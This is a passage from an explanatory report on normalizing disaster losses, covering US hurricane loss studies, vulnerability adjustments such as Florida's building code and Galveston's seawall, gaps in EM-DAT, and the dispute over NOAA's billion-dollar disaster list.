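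Willoughby and colleagues count 39 of these entries, almost 20% of the dataset, and list them among its "anomalies." Many of the values are identical; for example, twenty storms have a normalized loss of exactly $287 million, and six have $1.658 billion. All but one of the 39 struck between 1901 and 1969. The later *Reply to Pielke (2025)* again describes "troubling anomalies" in the 2018 data.

The filled-in losses have little effect on the total. Willoughby and colleagues list values that add up to about $33 billion, less than 2% of the roughly $2 trillion in the published study, and they agree that none of these storms is among the most damaging. These losses matter more for counting the damaging hurricanes in each decade or finding the typical loss.

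Filling the gaps with the median was a cautious choice. In the draft by Weinkle and colleagues, the median Category 1 hurricane has a normalized loss of $278 million, while the mean is $1.8 billion because a few of these storms were very costly. Using the mean would have added several times as much damage. The median is probably closer to the truth, since someone would likely have recorded a damage estimate for a storm that did serious damage. But $287 million is not an estimate of what a repeat of any particular one of those twenty hurricanes would cost.

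### How large an error to expect

Hurricane Ian is a rough test of how well normalized losses indicate what a similar storm would cost today. In September 2022, as Ian approached Florida, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter named four past storms that resembled it, including the 1921 Tampa Bay hurricane. The costliest of the four in Pielke's (2022) dataset was the 1944 hurricane, at more than $70 billion. Pielke warned that Ian could cost more, depending on its strength and where it came ashore. Muller and colleagues put Ian's cost at $113 billion, but they estimate only $52 billion for the 1944 storm and $7.3 billion for the 1921 storm. Ian was not an exact repeat of either storm, so the gap is not entirely due to normalization.

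The differences between the two studies measure the error more directly. Even for recent storms, the official ranges extend roughly 15% to 30% on either side of the best estimate. Older and newer tallies of the starting loss differ by a factor of 1.5 for Katrina and 2 for Harvey. The studies' growth-adjusted losses differ by about 30% for the 1926 Miami hurricane, a factor of 2 for the 1928 Lake Okeechobee hurricane and a factor of 3 for Galveston in 1900. Counting homes instead of people can raise or lower the estimate by another quarter.

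These errors can compound or partly cancel. A factor of about two in either direction is a reasonable uncertainty for a single normalized loss, so an estimate of $100 billion means between $50 billion and $200 billion. For an early storm near a city that has since boomed, a factor of three is safer.

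## Building codes, defences and warnings that the calculation leaves out

Both formulas update exposure but not vulnerability, so even with an accurate loss figure and the right list of counties, they would estimate an old storm's damage as if today's buildings were as vulnerable as those standing when it struck.

One more ratio would correct this:

normalized loss = nominal loss × inflation × real wealth per person × population of the affected counties × vulnerability

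The vulnerability ratio is the share of value that the hazard would destroy today, divided by the share it destroyed at the time. Leaving the ratio out is the same as setting it to one.

If buildings have improved, the same storm would destroy a smaller share of them today, and the standard formula overstates the present cost. The 1926 Miami hurricane normalizes to $178 billion with the housing-unit method. If the same wind and water now destroyed four-fifths of the share they destroyed in 1926, the correct figure would be $142 billion. If they destroyed half that share, it would be $89 billion.

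The ratio can also be above one. Neglected buildings decay, and modern contents can be more fragile. A flooded ground floor that once held a stone sink and wooden chairs may now hold plasterboard walls, kitchen appliances and an electric car. If the share lost had risen by a fifth since 1926, the published Miami estimate would be too low and should be $214 billion. The formula could underestimate losses in Tampa. Muller and colleagues note that much of the city's housing is old by Florida standards because no hurricane has forced it to rebuild.

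### What Florida's building code changed

Hurricane Andrew showed in 1992 that Florida builders had followed inadequate practices for decades. In response, the state adopted a strict statewide building code in 2001, which applies to all new homes and is designed mainly to reduce wind damage. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) used ten years of insurance payments to measure the code's effect and found that it cut windstorm losses by up to 72%.

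They compared homes according to when they were built, using policies, claims and payments from 2001 to 2010. The data covered about 12.5% of Florida's homes and included 593,663 claims worth over $8 billion, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarizes research for reporters. In The Regulatory Review's *Building for Disaster*, the researchers write that homes built to the code suffered 53% less damage than older ones and were also less likely to have a claim. The 72% combines the two effects. If the 53% refers to homes that had a claim, homes built to the code would have been about 40% less likely to have one, since 0.47 × 0.60 = 0.28.

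New homes also have newer roofs and windows, so some of the gap may reflect age rather than the code. *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation* used ratings of how well each Florida ZIP code adopts and enforces building rules, and found that stricter local practice cut wind losses by a further 15–25%.

Most homes are not new, so a 72% reduction for new homes implies a vulnerability ratio above 0.28 for all homes. If a quarter of the homes in a storm's path meet the code and the rest are as fragile as before, the ratio for wind damage to homes is 1 − (0.25 × 0.72), or 0.82. The ratio for the storm as a whole is closer to one, because the Florida studies measured only wind damage, and Willoughby and colleagues attribute 27% of normalized US hurricane damage to wind. If the code reduced that part by 18% and left the rest unchanged, total damage would fall by about 5%,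 and the Miami estimate would drop from $178 billion to $169 billion. This change is small compared with the other uncertainties in a single estimate. A storm that did nearly all its damage by wind would need a much larger correction.

The wealth factor makes the omission slightly worse. A stronger house costs more to build, and the added cost is included in the government's wealth series as more property that a storm could destroy. A stricter code therefore raises the normalized losses of old storms when it should lower them. The effect is minor, because Simmons and colleagues estimate that the code saves $6 in losses for every $1 it adds to building costs.

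Some normalizations include a vulnerability adjustment. Northern Australia strengthened its wind codes after Cyclone Tracy devastated Darwin in 1974. A 2019 study of Australian insurance losses, led by McAneney, adjusted older cyclone losses for the better construction that followed. Muller and colleagues wrote that they were developing similar adjustments for US hurricanes, and Mooney's 2025 study includes vulnerability in its calculation.

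### Charley and Ian

Hurricanes Charley (2004) and Ian (2022) both struck southwest Florida as Category 4 storms on similar tracks. Charley normalizes to $49 billion in 2022, while Ian cost $113 billion. Despite Ian's higher cost, Muller and colleagues think homes had more likely become sturdier between the two storms than more fragile. Charley destroyed many homes in Charlotte County, and owners replaced them with houses that met the new code. These sturdier houses probably reduced the cost of Ian.

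Ian cost more than Charley partly because its strongest winds lay 20 nautical miles from its center, compared with 5 for Charley, so they reached heavily built-up parts of Lee County that Charley's had missed. Ian was also slower, and it pushed a surge of 10 to 15 feet or more onto Fort Myers Beach, while Charley's surge peaked at 6 or 7 feet. The wind code did little to protect homes from that much water.

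The improvement in Charlotte County is therefore inferred from what owners rebuilt, and can't be confirmed from the two loss totals. A proper test would compare old and new houses on the same streets that faced the same wind, as researchers try to do statewide in the insurance studies.

Charley's normalized loss of $49 billion is meant to be what the same storm would have cost in 2022, but Charley removed many of the weakest houses in its path. The places with the largest recorded losses often changed their buildings most afterwards, so the formula is likely to overstate the loss from a repeat there. But a nearby town that the storm missed may still have its old houses.

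### Galveston's seawall

A sea wall reduces how much of a storm surge reaches houses, so a city loses a smaller share of its value to the same storm even if its buildings haven't changed.

Galveston built its seawall after the 1900 hurricane, then raised and strengthened it after the 1915 hurricane. Both storms did most of their damage by surge. Willoughby and colleagues use a dataset that puts the losses, normalized to 2018, at $172 billion for the 1900 storm and $121 billion for the 1915 storm, but they point out that similar storms might now do less damage. The formula multiplied both losses by the growth of the surrounding counties and did not account for the seawall.

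The 1900 hurricane hit Galveston before the seawall was built, so its recorded loss reflects none of today's protection. The wall was already standing when the 1915 hurricane hit, so that loss needs adjusting only for later strengthening. A single vulnerability ratio for Galveston would therefore be wrong for at least one of the storms. It would also be wrong for the mainland, where most of the growth has taken place and which the seawall was not built to protect.

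Defences are harder than building codes to express as a ratio because they tend to work almost completely or fail badly. Suppose a wall has a 90% chance of holding against a given surge, with a loss of $1 billion if it holds and $50 billion if it breaks. The average loss is $5.9 billion, but neither outcome produces that loss. If the only storm on record broke the wall, normalization gives $50 billion and leaves out the more likely outcome. The levees of New Orleans, rebuilt since Katrina, present the same problem on a larger scale.

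Protection can also encourage people to build in dangerous places. Cato Institute's *Do coastal building codes make stronger houses* raises the possibility that the rules attached to federal flood insurance make owners feel safe enough to take more risk. Vulnerability then falls while exposure rises, and the formula counts the extra houses but not the protection that encouraged people to build them.

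### Is vulnerability falling worldwide?

*Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards* (Formetta and Feyen, 2019) provides the broadest evidence. Formetta and Feyen took 16,412 floods, storms, droughts, heatwaves and cold spells between 1980 and 2016 from Munich Re's disaster database. For each event, they added up the GDP within a circle around its reported center, counting only flood-prone land for river and coastal floods. They then divided the reported loss by this GDP to get a loss rate, and did the same for deaths and population. Because the database does not record the area each event affected, they repeated the calculations with circles of 50, 100, 200 and 400 km.

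Between 1980–1989 and 2007–2016, the average loss rate fell nearly fivefold and the death rate about 6.5-fold. The decline appeared with every size of circle. It was fastest in the early years and in poorer countries, and it has since leveled off. The loss rate in 2007–2016 was still almost four times as high in lower-income countries as in higher-income ones.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Formetta and Feyen did not measure how strong each event was, so their loss rates reflect both hazard and vulnerability. They also used the median event for each hazard and year. The number of reported events grew by about 17 a year over the period, and Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* attributes part of the growth in such counts to better reporting. If the newly reported events were mostly small ones that did little damage, they would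 pull the median down even if no building had become stronger. The median is also a poor guide to the few huge disasters that dominate normalized losses. Formetta and Feyen warn that using GDP in place of property may exaggerate the decline in rich countries as their economies shift toward services.

*State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) is one of two later studies that deal with the missing hazard data. It used readings from seismographs, wind gauges and rain gauges to identify extreme events, then estimated the chance that each one caused a reported death. Richer countries were less vulnerable to every hazard except earthquakes. This supports the link between wealth and safety, but the study compares countries more than it follows them over time, and it covers only deaths.

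*Attribution of flood impacts shows strong benefits of adaptation in Europe* (Paprotny, Tilloy and colleagues, 2025) is the closer test. They studied 1,729 European floods from 1950 to 2020, which caused an estimated 83–96% of all flood damage and deaths there, and separated the effects of climate, exposure and vulnerability. Paprotny reports in *How adaptation has cut flood deaths and losses in Europe* (2025) that deaths and economic damage fell overall, although population and wealth grew. Feyen worked on both the European study and the global one, but their methods are quite different, so their agreement makes a real decline in vulnerability much more credible, at least for floods.

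Warnings probably explain some of the difference between deaths and property losses, because people can leave before a flood arrives but can't move their houses. *Trends in European flood risk over the past 150 years*, a 2017 study, found that flood deaths had fallen by 4.3% a year since 1950. Over some periods, financial losses normalized by wealth fell by only 0.4 to 0.7% a year, too little to distinguish from no change. Death rates are therefore a poor guide to the vulnerability ratio for property, and applying the 6.5-fold fall in mortality to a dollar loss would correct it far too much.

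### What better loss predictions reveal about vulnerability

Vessey, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Combining hazard, exposure and vulnerability data*, tested how well different kinds of information predict US hurricane losses, using 106 landfalls between 1979 and 2024. One method ranked the storms by wind speed alone and matched each to the loss of the same rank, so the storm with the fifth-strongest winds was assigned the fifth-largest loss. Its typical error was $35.6 billion. Ranking by central pressure, which is lower in stronger and larger storms, reduced the error to $26.4 billion. Their best model combined pressure, rainfall and an estimate of the buildings damaged, and had an error of $7.0 billion.

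The fall in error from $35.6 billion to $7.0 billion probably overstates how well the model would predict a new storm. Vessey and colleagues chose the weights that best fitted the same 106 storms on which they measured the error. Choosing weights is a kind of training, although they argue that their ranking method needs no training and so no separate test. When they used two other methods and predicted each storm from the remaining 105, the errors were $17.1 billion and $18.7 billion. The starting error also depends on the method. Wind speed alone had an error of $17.6 billion when they fitted a straight line to the losses instead of matching ranks. Matching ranks penalizes a poor predictor heavily, because misplacing one storm near the top of the list can put its estimated loss off by more than $100 billion.

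The added data do seem to help put storms in the right order. The correlation between predicted and actual ranks rose from 0.54 with wind speed alone to 0.87 in the better of the two tests on held-out storms. But very little of this improvement can come from knowing how vulnerable the buildings were. The damage estimate in the best model uses one curve for all buildings:

share of value lost = x³ ÷ (1 + x³), where x = (wind speed − 40) ÷ 100

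with wind speed in knots. Below 40 knots the curve gives no damage. At 90 knots it gives a loss of 11%, and at 140 knots a loss of half the value. A wooden house of 1980 and a code-built house of 2020 get the same result, so the curve mainly converts wind speed and the number of buildings into damage. The researchers also tried county data on building age and resistance to extreme weather, but the best model uses neither.

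The model's predicted losses have the same limitation. Vessey and colleagues normalized the losses used to fit it to 2024 with the housing-unit formula, which sets the vulnerability ratio to one. If Florida's homes became stronger over the period, the older normalized losses are too high, and the model was fitted to reproduce those overestimates. One of its larger errors is for Charley, with a predicted loss of about $20 billion compared with $40.1 billion in the normalized data. The error could arise because almost every home Charley hit predated the new code, which a single fixed curve can't account for, or because the storm was unusually small.

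The study is therefore good evidence that a storm's loss depends heavily on what it hits. It can't show whether vulnerability has changed, or how much a measure of vulnerability would improve predictions by itself. Vessey and colleagues list the lack of detailed vulnerability data that vary over time as a key gap.

### Could a flat series hide worsening storms?

In the earlier example of the invented town, a stricter building code could have hidden a stronger storm. The same could happen in a real series of losses, because what remains after normalization depends on two things:

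normalized loss ∝ damaging power of the hazard × vulnerability when the storm struck

If vulnerability fell by 1% a year for fifty years, it would end up about 40% lower. Storms could then have become about 65% more damaging to any given building, and the normalized series would still be flat. Critics of the no-trend result therefore argue that better buildings, defences and forecasts may have hidden the effect of a changing climate.

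A drift of this size is plausible. In the earlier example, the ratio for wind damage to Florida homes fell from 1 to 0.82 as a quarter of the stock came to meet the code. If that took about twenty years, the ratio fell by nearly 1% a year. The rate for all hurricane damage would be much lower, because the code does little to reduce water damage.

In Europe, adaptation appears to have masked the effect of climate change on flood losses. In PreventionWeb's *70 years data reveal adaptation measures slash European flood losses and fatalities*, Paprotny says that flood protection and other measures have "largely offset" the added risk from climate change and from building on flood plains. Normalizing those losses for exposure alone would therefore miss much of the climate's contribution. Progress in adaptation has slowed in the past twenty years, and in PIK's *70 years of data show adaptation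 reducing Europe’s flood losses*, the study's co-author Katja Frieler warns that adaptation has limits. Once vulnerability stops falling, the normalized losses should fully reflect any further increase in the hazard.

Researchers who find no trend in US hurricane losses don't generally deny that vulnerability has fallen. In *Global Disasters*, Pielke calls Formetta and Feyen's paper "one of the most important climate-related analyses" of the past decade. But the fivefold decline in vulnerability they found cannot simply be applied to US hurricanes. If vulnerability had fallen that much while normalized losses stayed flat, the storms would have to have become nearly five times as damaging in under thirty years, which is hard to believe.

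The reply to the masking argument relies on a separate record of the hazard. Meteorologists have counted US hurricane landfalls and estimated their strength since 1900, and those records do not depend on how anyone builds. If falling vulnerability had seriously biased the losses, normalized damage should have declined relative to the landfall record. Muller and colleagues note that earlier studies instead found flat losses, consistent with a flat record of landfalls. On this view, any bias from vulnerability must be small.

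A match between normalized losses and landfalls is, on its own, weak evidence that the normalization is unbiased, because two biases can cancel. Suppose vulnerability falls by 1% a year while damage reports become 1% more complete each year, as agencies count more of the flooding. Normalized losses would still follow the landfalls closely, hiding both errors. If the hazard was flat, the researcher would correctly find no trend, but only because the errors happened to cancel.

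The more serious possibility is that storms have changed in ways that landfall counts don't capture. The counts sort hurricanes by wind speed, but surge and freshwater flooding cause most of the damage. If storms brought more rain and higher surges, and stronger buildings and better defences offset the extra damage, the landfall record and the normalized losses would both stay flat while the hazard got worse. Muller and colleagues expect rising seas and heavier rain to add to future losses, and Vessey and colleagues confirm that wind speed alone is a poor guide to a hurricane's cost.

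The landfall comparison still limits how much vulnerability could have changed while normalized losses stayed flat. Vulnerability could not have halved within a couple of decades unless some other change had almost exactly offset it. A drift of half a percent or one percent a year is much harder to rule out, because a handful of storms dominate the losses and their damage varies greatly. To detect it, researchers would need to measure the hazard and the buildings separately for each storm, as Paprotny and colleagues did for European floods.

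## Events missing from disaster records

Normalization can adjust only recorded losses. Many disasters were never recorded, and many others were recorded without a damage figure. Lists limited to events above a fixed loss include more events as property accumulates, even if the weather stays the same. Any of these problems can create a false trend or hide a real one.

### Small hurricanes before 1940

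Willoughby and colleagues count 275 storms that did damage in the United States between 1900 and 2022, averaging 5.75 every five years before 1940 and 13.47 afterwards. Part of the increase could be real, since the planet was cooler at first and the Atlantic had a quiet period early in the century. But the early record is especially short of storms that caused little damage, which points to incomplete reporting and to records that merged several landfalls into one entry. The early record does include costly storms, and three of the six most damaging five-year periods, after normalization, began before 1930.

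Omitting small storms from a record barely changes the total loss, but it can badly distort the average loss per storm. Suppose that in every five-year period, three large hurricanes cost $20 billion each and ten small ones cost $0.2 billion each, in present-day terms. The total is $62 billion, or $4.8 billion per storm. If the record for an early period omits seven of the small storms, its total is still $60.6 billion, but its average is $10.1 billion. A comparison of the averages would suggest that hurricanes had become about half as damaging, even though only the record-keeping had changed.

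The real data show the same effect. Willoughby and colleagues fitted a trend line to the normalized losses of individual storms and found a decline of about 1.06% a year, which they call spurious. They had fitted the line to the logarithms of the losses, which gives storms with small losses far more influence on the trend than they have on total losses. When they instead added up the losses in each five-year period, the trend line rose by about 1.06% a year.

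Normalized totals are reliable only if the storms missing from the record would still cause small losses today. The 1921 Tampa Bay hurricane's loss grew more than 2,400-fold when normalized, so a storm that did $400,000 of damage there that year would normalize to about $1 billion. A hurricane that crossed a nearly empty stretch of coast may have done too little damage to be recorded, but the same storm could cause very large losses now.

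### What the global database leaves out

One of the most widely cited records of disasters worldwide is EM-DAT, the Emergency Events Database, which a research center at the University of Louvain in Belgium has run since 1988. It holds over 26,000 disasters since 1900, about two-thirds of them from natural hazards. EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria* require at least one of the following:

- at least ten people dead or missing
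- at least 100 people affected, injured or homeless
- an emergency declaration or a call for international assistance

For older events without figures, the staff also accept descriptions such as "the worst disaster in a country or region."

None of EM-DAT's main criteria concerns financial losses, so the database may omit a hailstorm that wrecks thousands of cars but hurts nobody. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* gives another example, in which lightning kills nine people in a village of 90. If the village copes with help from nearby, the database omits the event.

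Events that qualify can still be missed. According to Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues in *EM-DAT*, the database's staff need two separate sources before they publish an entry, and the news agency AFP has supplied figures for more entries since 2000 than any other source. Databases that depend on news reports, including AI incident databases, will miss events that no journalist covered.

Losses from small events can add up to far more than they do for US hurricanes. Between 1971 and 2002, EM-DAT recorded 97 disasters in Colombia, while DesInventar, a database in which countries can log events of any size, recorded more than 19,000. According to In Development's *Disaster Data's Shaky Foundations Undermine Relief*, the small events together caused over $1.65 billion in damage, about seven times the loss from the eruption of Nevado del Ruiz, one of the country's deadliest disasters.

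Coverage has also improved over time. The number of disasters in EM-DAT starts to climb in the 1960s, around the time the US government set up the disaster-aid office whose data later formed the core of the database. Satellites, personal computers and the web then made it easier to learn of distant disasters. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* strongly advises researchers to leave out data from before 2000 when looking for trends. Coverage is still uneven between countries. Seven countries, including Japan, France and the United States, account for 32% of the heatwaves recorded from 2000 to 2024, while heatwaves in sub-Saharan Africa often go unrecorded.

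### Events without a loss figure

Many of the disasters that EM-DAT does record have no damage figure to normalize. Of the 11,124 natural disasters it lists for 1990 to 2020, between 41.5% and 96.2% lack data on economic harm, depending on the measure, compared with 1.3% to 22.3% for human harm (EM-DAT, 2024).

These gaps depend partly on the type of disaster, its severity, the year, and the country's income, so a researcher can't estimate the total just by scaling up the known losses. *Economic losses, poverty & disasters*, a report from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), found that high-income countries reported losses from 53% of their disasters between 1998 and 2017, compared with only 13% for low-income countries.

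A gap this large can reverse a comparison between countries. Suppose two countries each had 100 disasters costing $10 million apiece. At these reporting rates, the richer country's recorded losses would be $530 million and the poorer one's $130 million. If the poorer country later began reporting as often as the richer one, its recorded losses would roughly quadruple even if its disasters had not changed. Normalizing for inflation, wealth and population would not remove this false trend.

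Countries report deaths more completely than economic losses, and the death figures give a very different picture of who suffers most. Since 2000, disasters have killed an average of 130 people per million living in the affected areas of low-income countries, compared with 18 per million in high-income ones.

### The billion-dollar list

In the late 1990s, NOAA began publishing a list of US weather disasters that each cost at least $1 billion. It became one of the country's most quoted disaster statistics. In 2023, President Biden cited it when he said that such disasters now struck about every three weeks, compared with every four months in the 1980s. Since 2011, NOAA has adjusted the past losses on the list for consumer prices, but not for growth in population or property.

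As a result, a storm of the same strength can make the list later only because there is more property to destroy. Suppose a region had property worth $12 billion in 1980, measured in 2024 prices, and a storm that year destroyed 5% of it. The $600 million loss would be too small for the list. If the region's property then grew by 2% a year after inflation, an identical storm would have cost $1 billion by 2006 and $1.4 billion by 2024. If such a storm struck every year, the list would include only those from 2006 onward.

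*Frequently Asked Questions*, from Climate Central, the nonprofit that now runs the list of billion-dollar US weather disasters, calls the $1 billion threshold arbitrary but says these events cause over 80% of the damage from all recorded US weather disasters, and that their share is growing. With a fixed threshold, this share would grow as property accumulates, so its growth alone is not evidence of worse weather.

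Pielke (2024), in *Scientific integrity and U.S. "Billion Dollar Disasters"*, criticized NOAA for treating the rising count of billion-dollar disasters as partly a sign of climate change without first adjusting for exposure. NOAA's list put Hurricane Andrew's losses at $58.9 billion in 2023 prices, while Pielke's estimate, normalized to 2023, was $119.9 billion. He also objected that outsiders could not check the figures. NOAA estimated losses from Hurricane Idalia in 2023 at $3.6 billion, although Florida had counted only about $310 million in insured losses by that November.

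Pielke also suspected that NOAA's list had become better at including small disasters. The number of disasters costing $1–2 billion was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, then rose sharply from 2008. Gradual growth in property would not explain such a sudden rise, which looks more like a change in how NOAA compiled the list. NOAA did not publish its methods, so outsiders could not confirm this.

NOAA's stated rule was to add old disasters to its billion-dollar list once inflation raised their adjusted losses above $1 billion, which in principle would treat small disasters from every year alike. A loss of about $260 million in 1980 equals $1 billion in 2024 dollars. Pielke (2024), in *Billion Dollar Disasters on Steroids*, compared 18 versions of the list and found that NOAA had added 30 older disasters since 2020, most of them years or even decades after their adjusted losses first passed $1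 billion. If other qualifying disasters are still missing, the count for early years is too low.

He gives another figure, which is weaker evidence. Of the 91 disasters from any year that were added to the record since 2020, 55 would not have reached $1 billion in 1980s or 1990s dollars. This biases the trend only if similar disasters from those decades are missing, since the rule should include them too.

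NOAA agreed in August 2024 to improve its documentation but defended its estimate for Hurricane Idalia, according to *Billion Dollar Disasters* (2024), a post in Pielke's newsletter, The Honest Broker.

### The quarrel over the average disaster

Pielke also reported that the average loss per disaster on the list had fallen by about 80% since 1980 as a share of GDP. In *Roger Pielke Jr.’s Appallingly Bad Analysis of Billion Dollar Disasters*, a rebuttal archived at York University in Canada, Fix (2025) argues that the threshold produces this decline. US GDP was about $2.9 trillion in 1980 and $29 trillion in 2024, so the threshold fell from about 0.009% of GDP to about 0.003%. The list therefore includes increasingly small disasters relative to the economy, and these lower the average. The hurricane record is distorted in the same way because small storms are missing from the early years.

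Fix found a second error: Pielke compared losses adjusted by the consumer price index with GDP adjusted by the GDP deflator, which has risen more slowly since 1980. In Fix's example, someone spends exactly a year's income on a car in 1980. Adjusting the price by the consumer price index and the income by the deflator makes the car appear to have cost 120% of that income. The same mismatch overstates early disaster losses relative to GDP, which steepens the decline. As with the normalization formulas, the choice of index cancels out only if the same index is used for both losses and GDP.

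To remove the threshold effect, Fix kept only disasters that cost more than about 0.008% of GDP and dropped the earliest years, when the list's own threshold was higher than this cutoff. Among the remaining disasters, the average loss showed no trend, but the number of disasters rose. Total losses rose slightly faster than GDP, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.06). By 2024, Fix's cutoff was about $2.3 billion, so the rising count does not depend much on the small recent disasters that Pielke questioned.

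Fix is right about the average, and Pielke had already named the influx of small disasters as one likely reason for the decline. But the rebuttal does not show that the list is evidence of climate change. Fix accepts that the list's sources are opaque, and notes that house prices have risen faster than incomes, which could also explain why more disasters pass a threshold tied to GDP. Pielke has stronger evidence from a different database, in which total US weather losses did not increase as a share of GDP from 1990 to 2019. Small events affect a total much less than an average, although thirty years is a short period for losses that vary so much.

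NOAA announced on May 8, 2025 that it was retiring its list, *Billion Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* (2025), and would not update it beyond 2024, citing changing priorities, legal mandates and staffing. Climate Central took over the list that July, with the same methods and lead scientist, Adam Smith. Its version, *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters*, had counted 453 events by September 2026, costing more than $3.2 trillion in total. Climate Central says that growth in exposure and vulnerability helps explain the rising costs, but it still adjusts them only for consumer prices.

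Researchers still use the data. For example, *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk* (Medina and Wei, 2026) uses the list's severe-storm losses to test designs for catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after very large losses.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to raise the threshold until the record is probably complete above it in every year. In the invented region, property grew 2.4-fold between 1980 and 2024, so a 1980 storm just below the list's $1 billion threshold would normalize to nearly $2.4 billion. The normalized list is complete for the whole period only above $2.4 billion, so a fair comparison must exclude smaller events. Climate Central planned to extend its data down to losses of $100 million, which would lower that level to $240 million. A high threshold is a poor choice for places like Colombia, where small events cause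 much of the damage.

Starting the series later avoids the years with the poorest records but leaves fewer large events to study. Willoughby and colleagues recalculated their five-year trend with start years of 1910, 1920, 1930 and 1940. The slope stayed at about 1% a year, which suggests that missing early storms did not create it, but the statistical evidence was weaker with the 1940 start. That start also removes the 1926 Miami hurricane and both Galveston hurricanes, which are among the most useful events in the record for an insurer that wants to know how bad a storm can be.

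Researchers can also estimate missing losses, as some have for European floods. The simplest methods fill each blank with the median loss of similar events, as Weinkle and colleagues did for hurricanes. This understates how much losses varied and makes the results look too certain. EM-DAT's managers recommend more advanced methods, such as multiple imputation. The researcher fills each blank with a random draw from a statistical model, repeats this to make perhaps 20 complete datasets, analyzes each one, and combines the results. The spread between the results shows how much uncertainty the missing data add. The combined result depends partly on the model, and heavily so when most losses are missing, as in low-income countries. Deleting incomplete entries is easier, but it biases the results when the gaps are not random.

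Filling in losses also works only for events that somebody listed. To find the others, researchers need physical records such as storm tracks, earthquake readings and river levels, which do not depend on anyone reporting damage. These records also have gaps, especially where instruments were scarce, and they measure the hazard rather than the harm it caused. Temperature records can show that an unlisted heatwave took place, but estimating how many people it killed requires death records, or a model built from places that kept them.

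## Studies that find no trend in US hurricane losses

Three studies of US hurricanes, each extending the one before, found no upward trend in losses after adjusting for inflation, wealth and coastal growth. Pielke and Landsea worked on all three.

| Study | Storms covered | Normalized to | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pielke and Landsea, 1998 | 244 storms, 1925–1995 | 1995 | $4.8 billion |
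| Pielke, Landsea and four co-authors, 2006 draft (published 2008) | storms with recorded damage, 1900–2005 | 2005 | $10–11 billion |
| Weinkle and colleagues, 2018 | 197 hurricanes, 1900–2017 | 2018 | $16.7 billion |

The average more than triples from the first study to the last, mainly because each study normalizes to a later year.

In 1998, Pielke and Landsea looked for a trend by comparing decades, without a formal statistical test. Normalized losses averaged $17.7 billion a year in the late 1920s, $2.2 billion in the 1980s and $6.6 billion in the early 1990s. These averages depend heavily on single storms. The 1926 Miami hurricane accounts for over four-fifths of the losses in the late 1920s, and Hurricane Andrew accounts for a similar share in the early 1990s.

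The 2006 draft by Pielke, Landsea and new co-authors extended the series back to 1900 and forward to include Katrina. It found that 1996–2005 was the second-costliest decade of the period, behind 1926–1935. Again, a few storms dominated the losses. The Miami hurricane caused 70% of the losses in 1926–1935, and Katrina caused about 40% of those in 1996–2005.

Weinkle and colleagues used statistical tests and found no significant trend in normalized losses over the whole period. They left out 157 weaker storms, which had caused less than 2% of earlier losses, and counted 206 landfalls by the remaining 197 hurricanes. Normalized losses totaled nearly $2 trillion with either the population or the housing-unit method. They were high early in the twentieth century, low in the 1970s and 1980s, and high again in the 2000s. Starting the series in other years of the twentieth century did not change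 how closely the losses followed the landfall record.

The result can depend on what researchers test. Grinsted and Ditlevsen (2014), in *Trends in normalized hurricane damages in the US*, analyzed a version of the data kept by the insurer ICAT. They found no significant trend in the distribution of losses, but a significant increase in the frequency of extreme losses. The second finding is based on the assumption that the mix of small and large losses stayed the same. If so, more recorded storms would imply more extreme ones, so gaps in the early record could have created some of the trend. In the 2006 draft, 32 storms that came ashore before 1940 have no reported damage, compared with only eight since.

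### Checking the losses against landfalls

Pielke and his co-authors check a normalized loss series for bias by comparing it with the weather record. Properly normalized losses should rise if hurricanes hit the coast more often or with stronger winds, and stay flat if they don't. Pielke (2010) argues in *Normalized US Hurricane Losses 1900* that a significant bias would make the loss and weather trends diverge.

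Hurricane landfalls appear to show no long-term trend. A 2018 study by the hurricane researcher Philip Klotzbach and three co-authors, including Pielke, found no significant trend since 1900 in how many hurricanes, or major hurricanes (Category 3 and above), struck the mainland United States. In 2012, Weinkle and other researchers assembled a worldwide landfall record and found no significant long-term trend globally or in any ocean basin.

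Weinkle and colleagues therefore concluded in 2018 that their normalized losses had no overall bias. They thought it more likely that several biases canceled out than that every adjustment was right.

The 2006 draft also checks for bias by comparing storms of the same category over time. If the adjustments were too small for old storms, a Category 3 hurricane from the 1920s would tend to have a lower normalized loss than one from the 1990s. The draft finds no such pattern. This test is more direct because it holds wind strength roughly constant, but the sample is small. Only 20 Category 4 and three Category 5 hurricanes made landfall between 1900 and 2017, and their losses depended greatly on whether they hit a city.

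Pielke gives two more reasons for confidence in the results. One is that other researchers have replicated them, although replications that start from the same damage reports share any errors in those reports. The other is that the normalized losses vary with El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes.

NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) links below-normal Atlantic activity in the 2026 season to a very strong El Niño. The season's only Atlantic hurricane was Isaias, which hit the Florida Panhandle at Category 2, according to ABC News' *Atlantic sees fewest named storms since 2014* (2026). An average season has seven hurricanes.

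El Niño's influence is visible in the normalized losses, which suggests that they reflect real differences between years. But this is a poor test for slow bias, because El Niño years occur throughout the century. An error that grew by 1% a year would affect them about as much as other years, so the difference between the two groups would hardly change.

### Why the check limits what losses can reveal about climate

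Comparing normalized losses with landfalls is a reasonable way to test the method, but losses checked this way add little evidence about the climate. Researchers use the lack of a trend in landfalls to argue that the normalized losses are sound. If they then cite the lack of a trend in losses as evidence that hurricanes haven't worsened, they are using the landfall record twice. Readers who trust that record don't need the losses to reach the conclusion, and the test offers little reassurance to those who think the record misses important changes.

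In *Normalized US Hurricane Losses 1900-2013*, Pielke (2014) argues that because US hurricanes have not become more frequent or intense, "there is simply no basis to expect an increase in normalized losses."

Checking normalized losses against landfall trends could also lead researchers to reject a new finding. If hurricanes became more destructive because they brought heavier rain, but their number and wind speed did not change, normalized losses would rise while landfalls stayed flat. A researcher relying on the check would conclude that the normalization was biased, even though the rise reflected a real change in the hazard. To tell the two apart, the researcher would need to compare the losses with records of rain and surge as well as wind.

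Weinkle and colleagues advise against using normalized losses to look for climate trends, because climate data are better for that purpose. Pielke and Landsea, however, wrote in 1998 that the normalized losses contained a climate signal, a decline in damage in recent decades. They used the series to refute claims that climate change was driving up hurricane costs.

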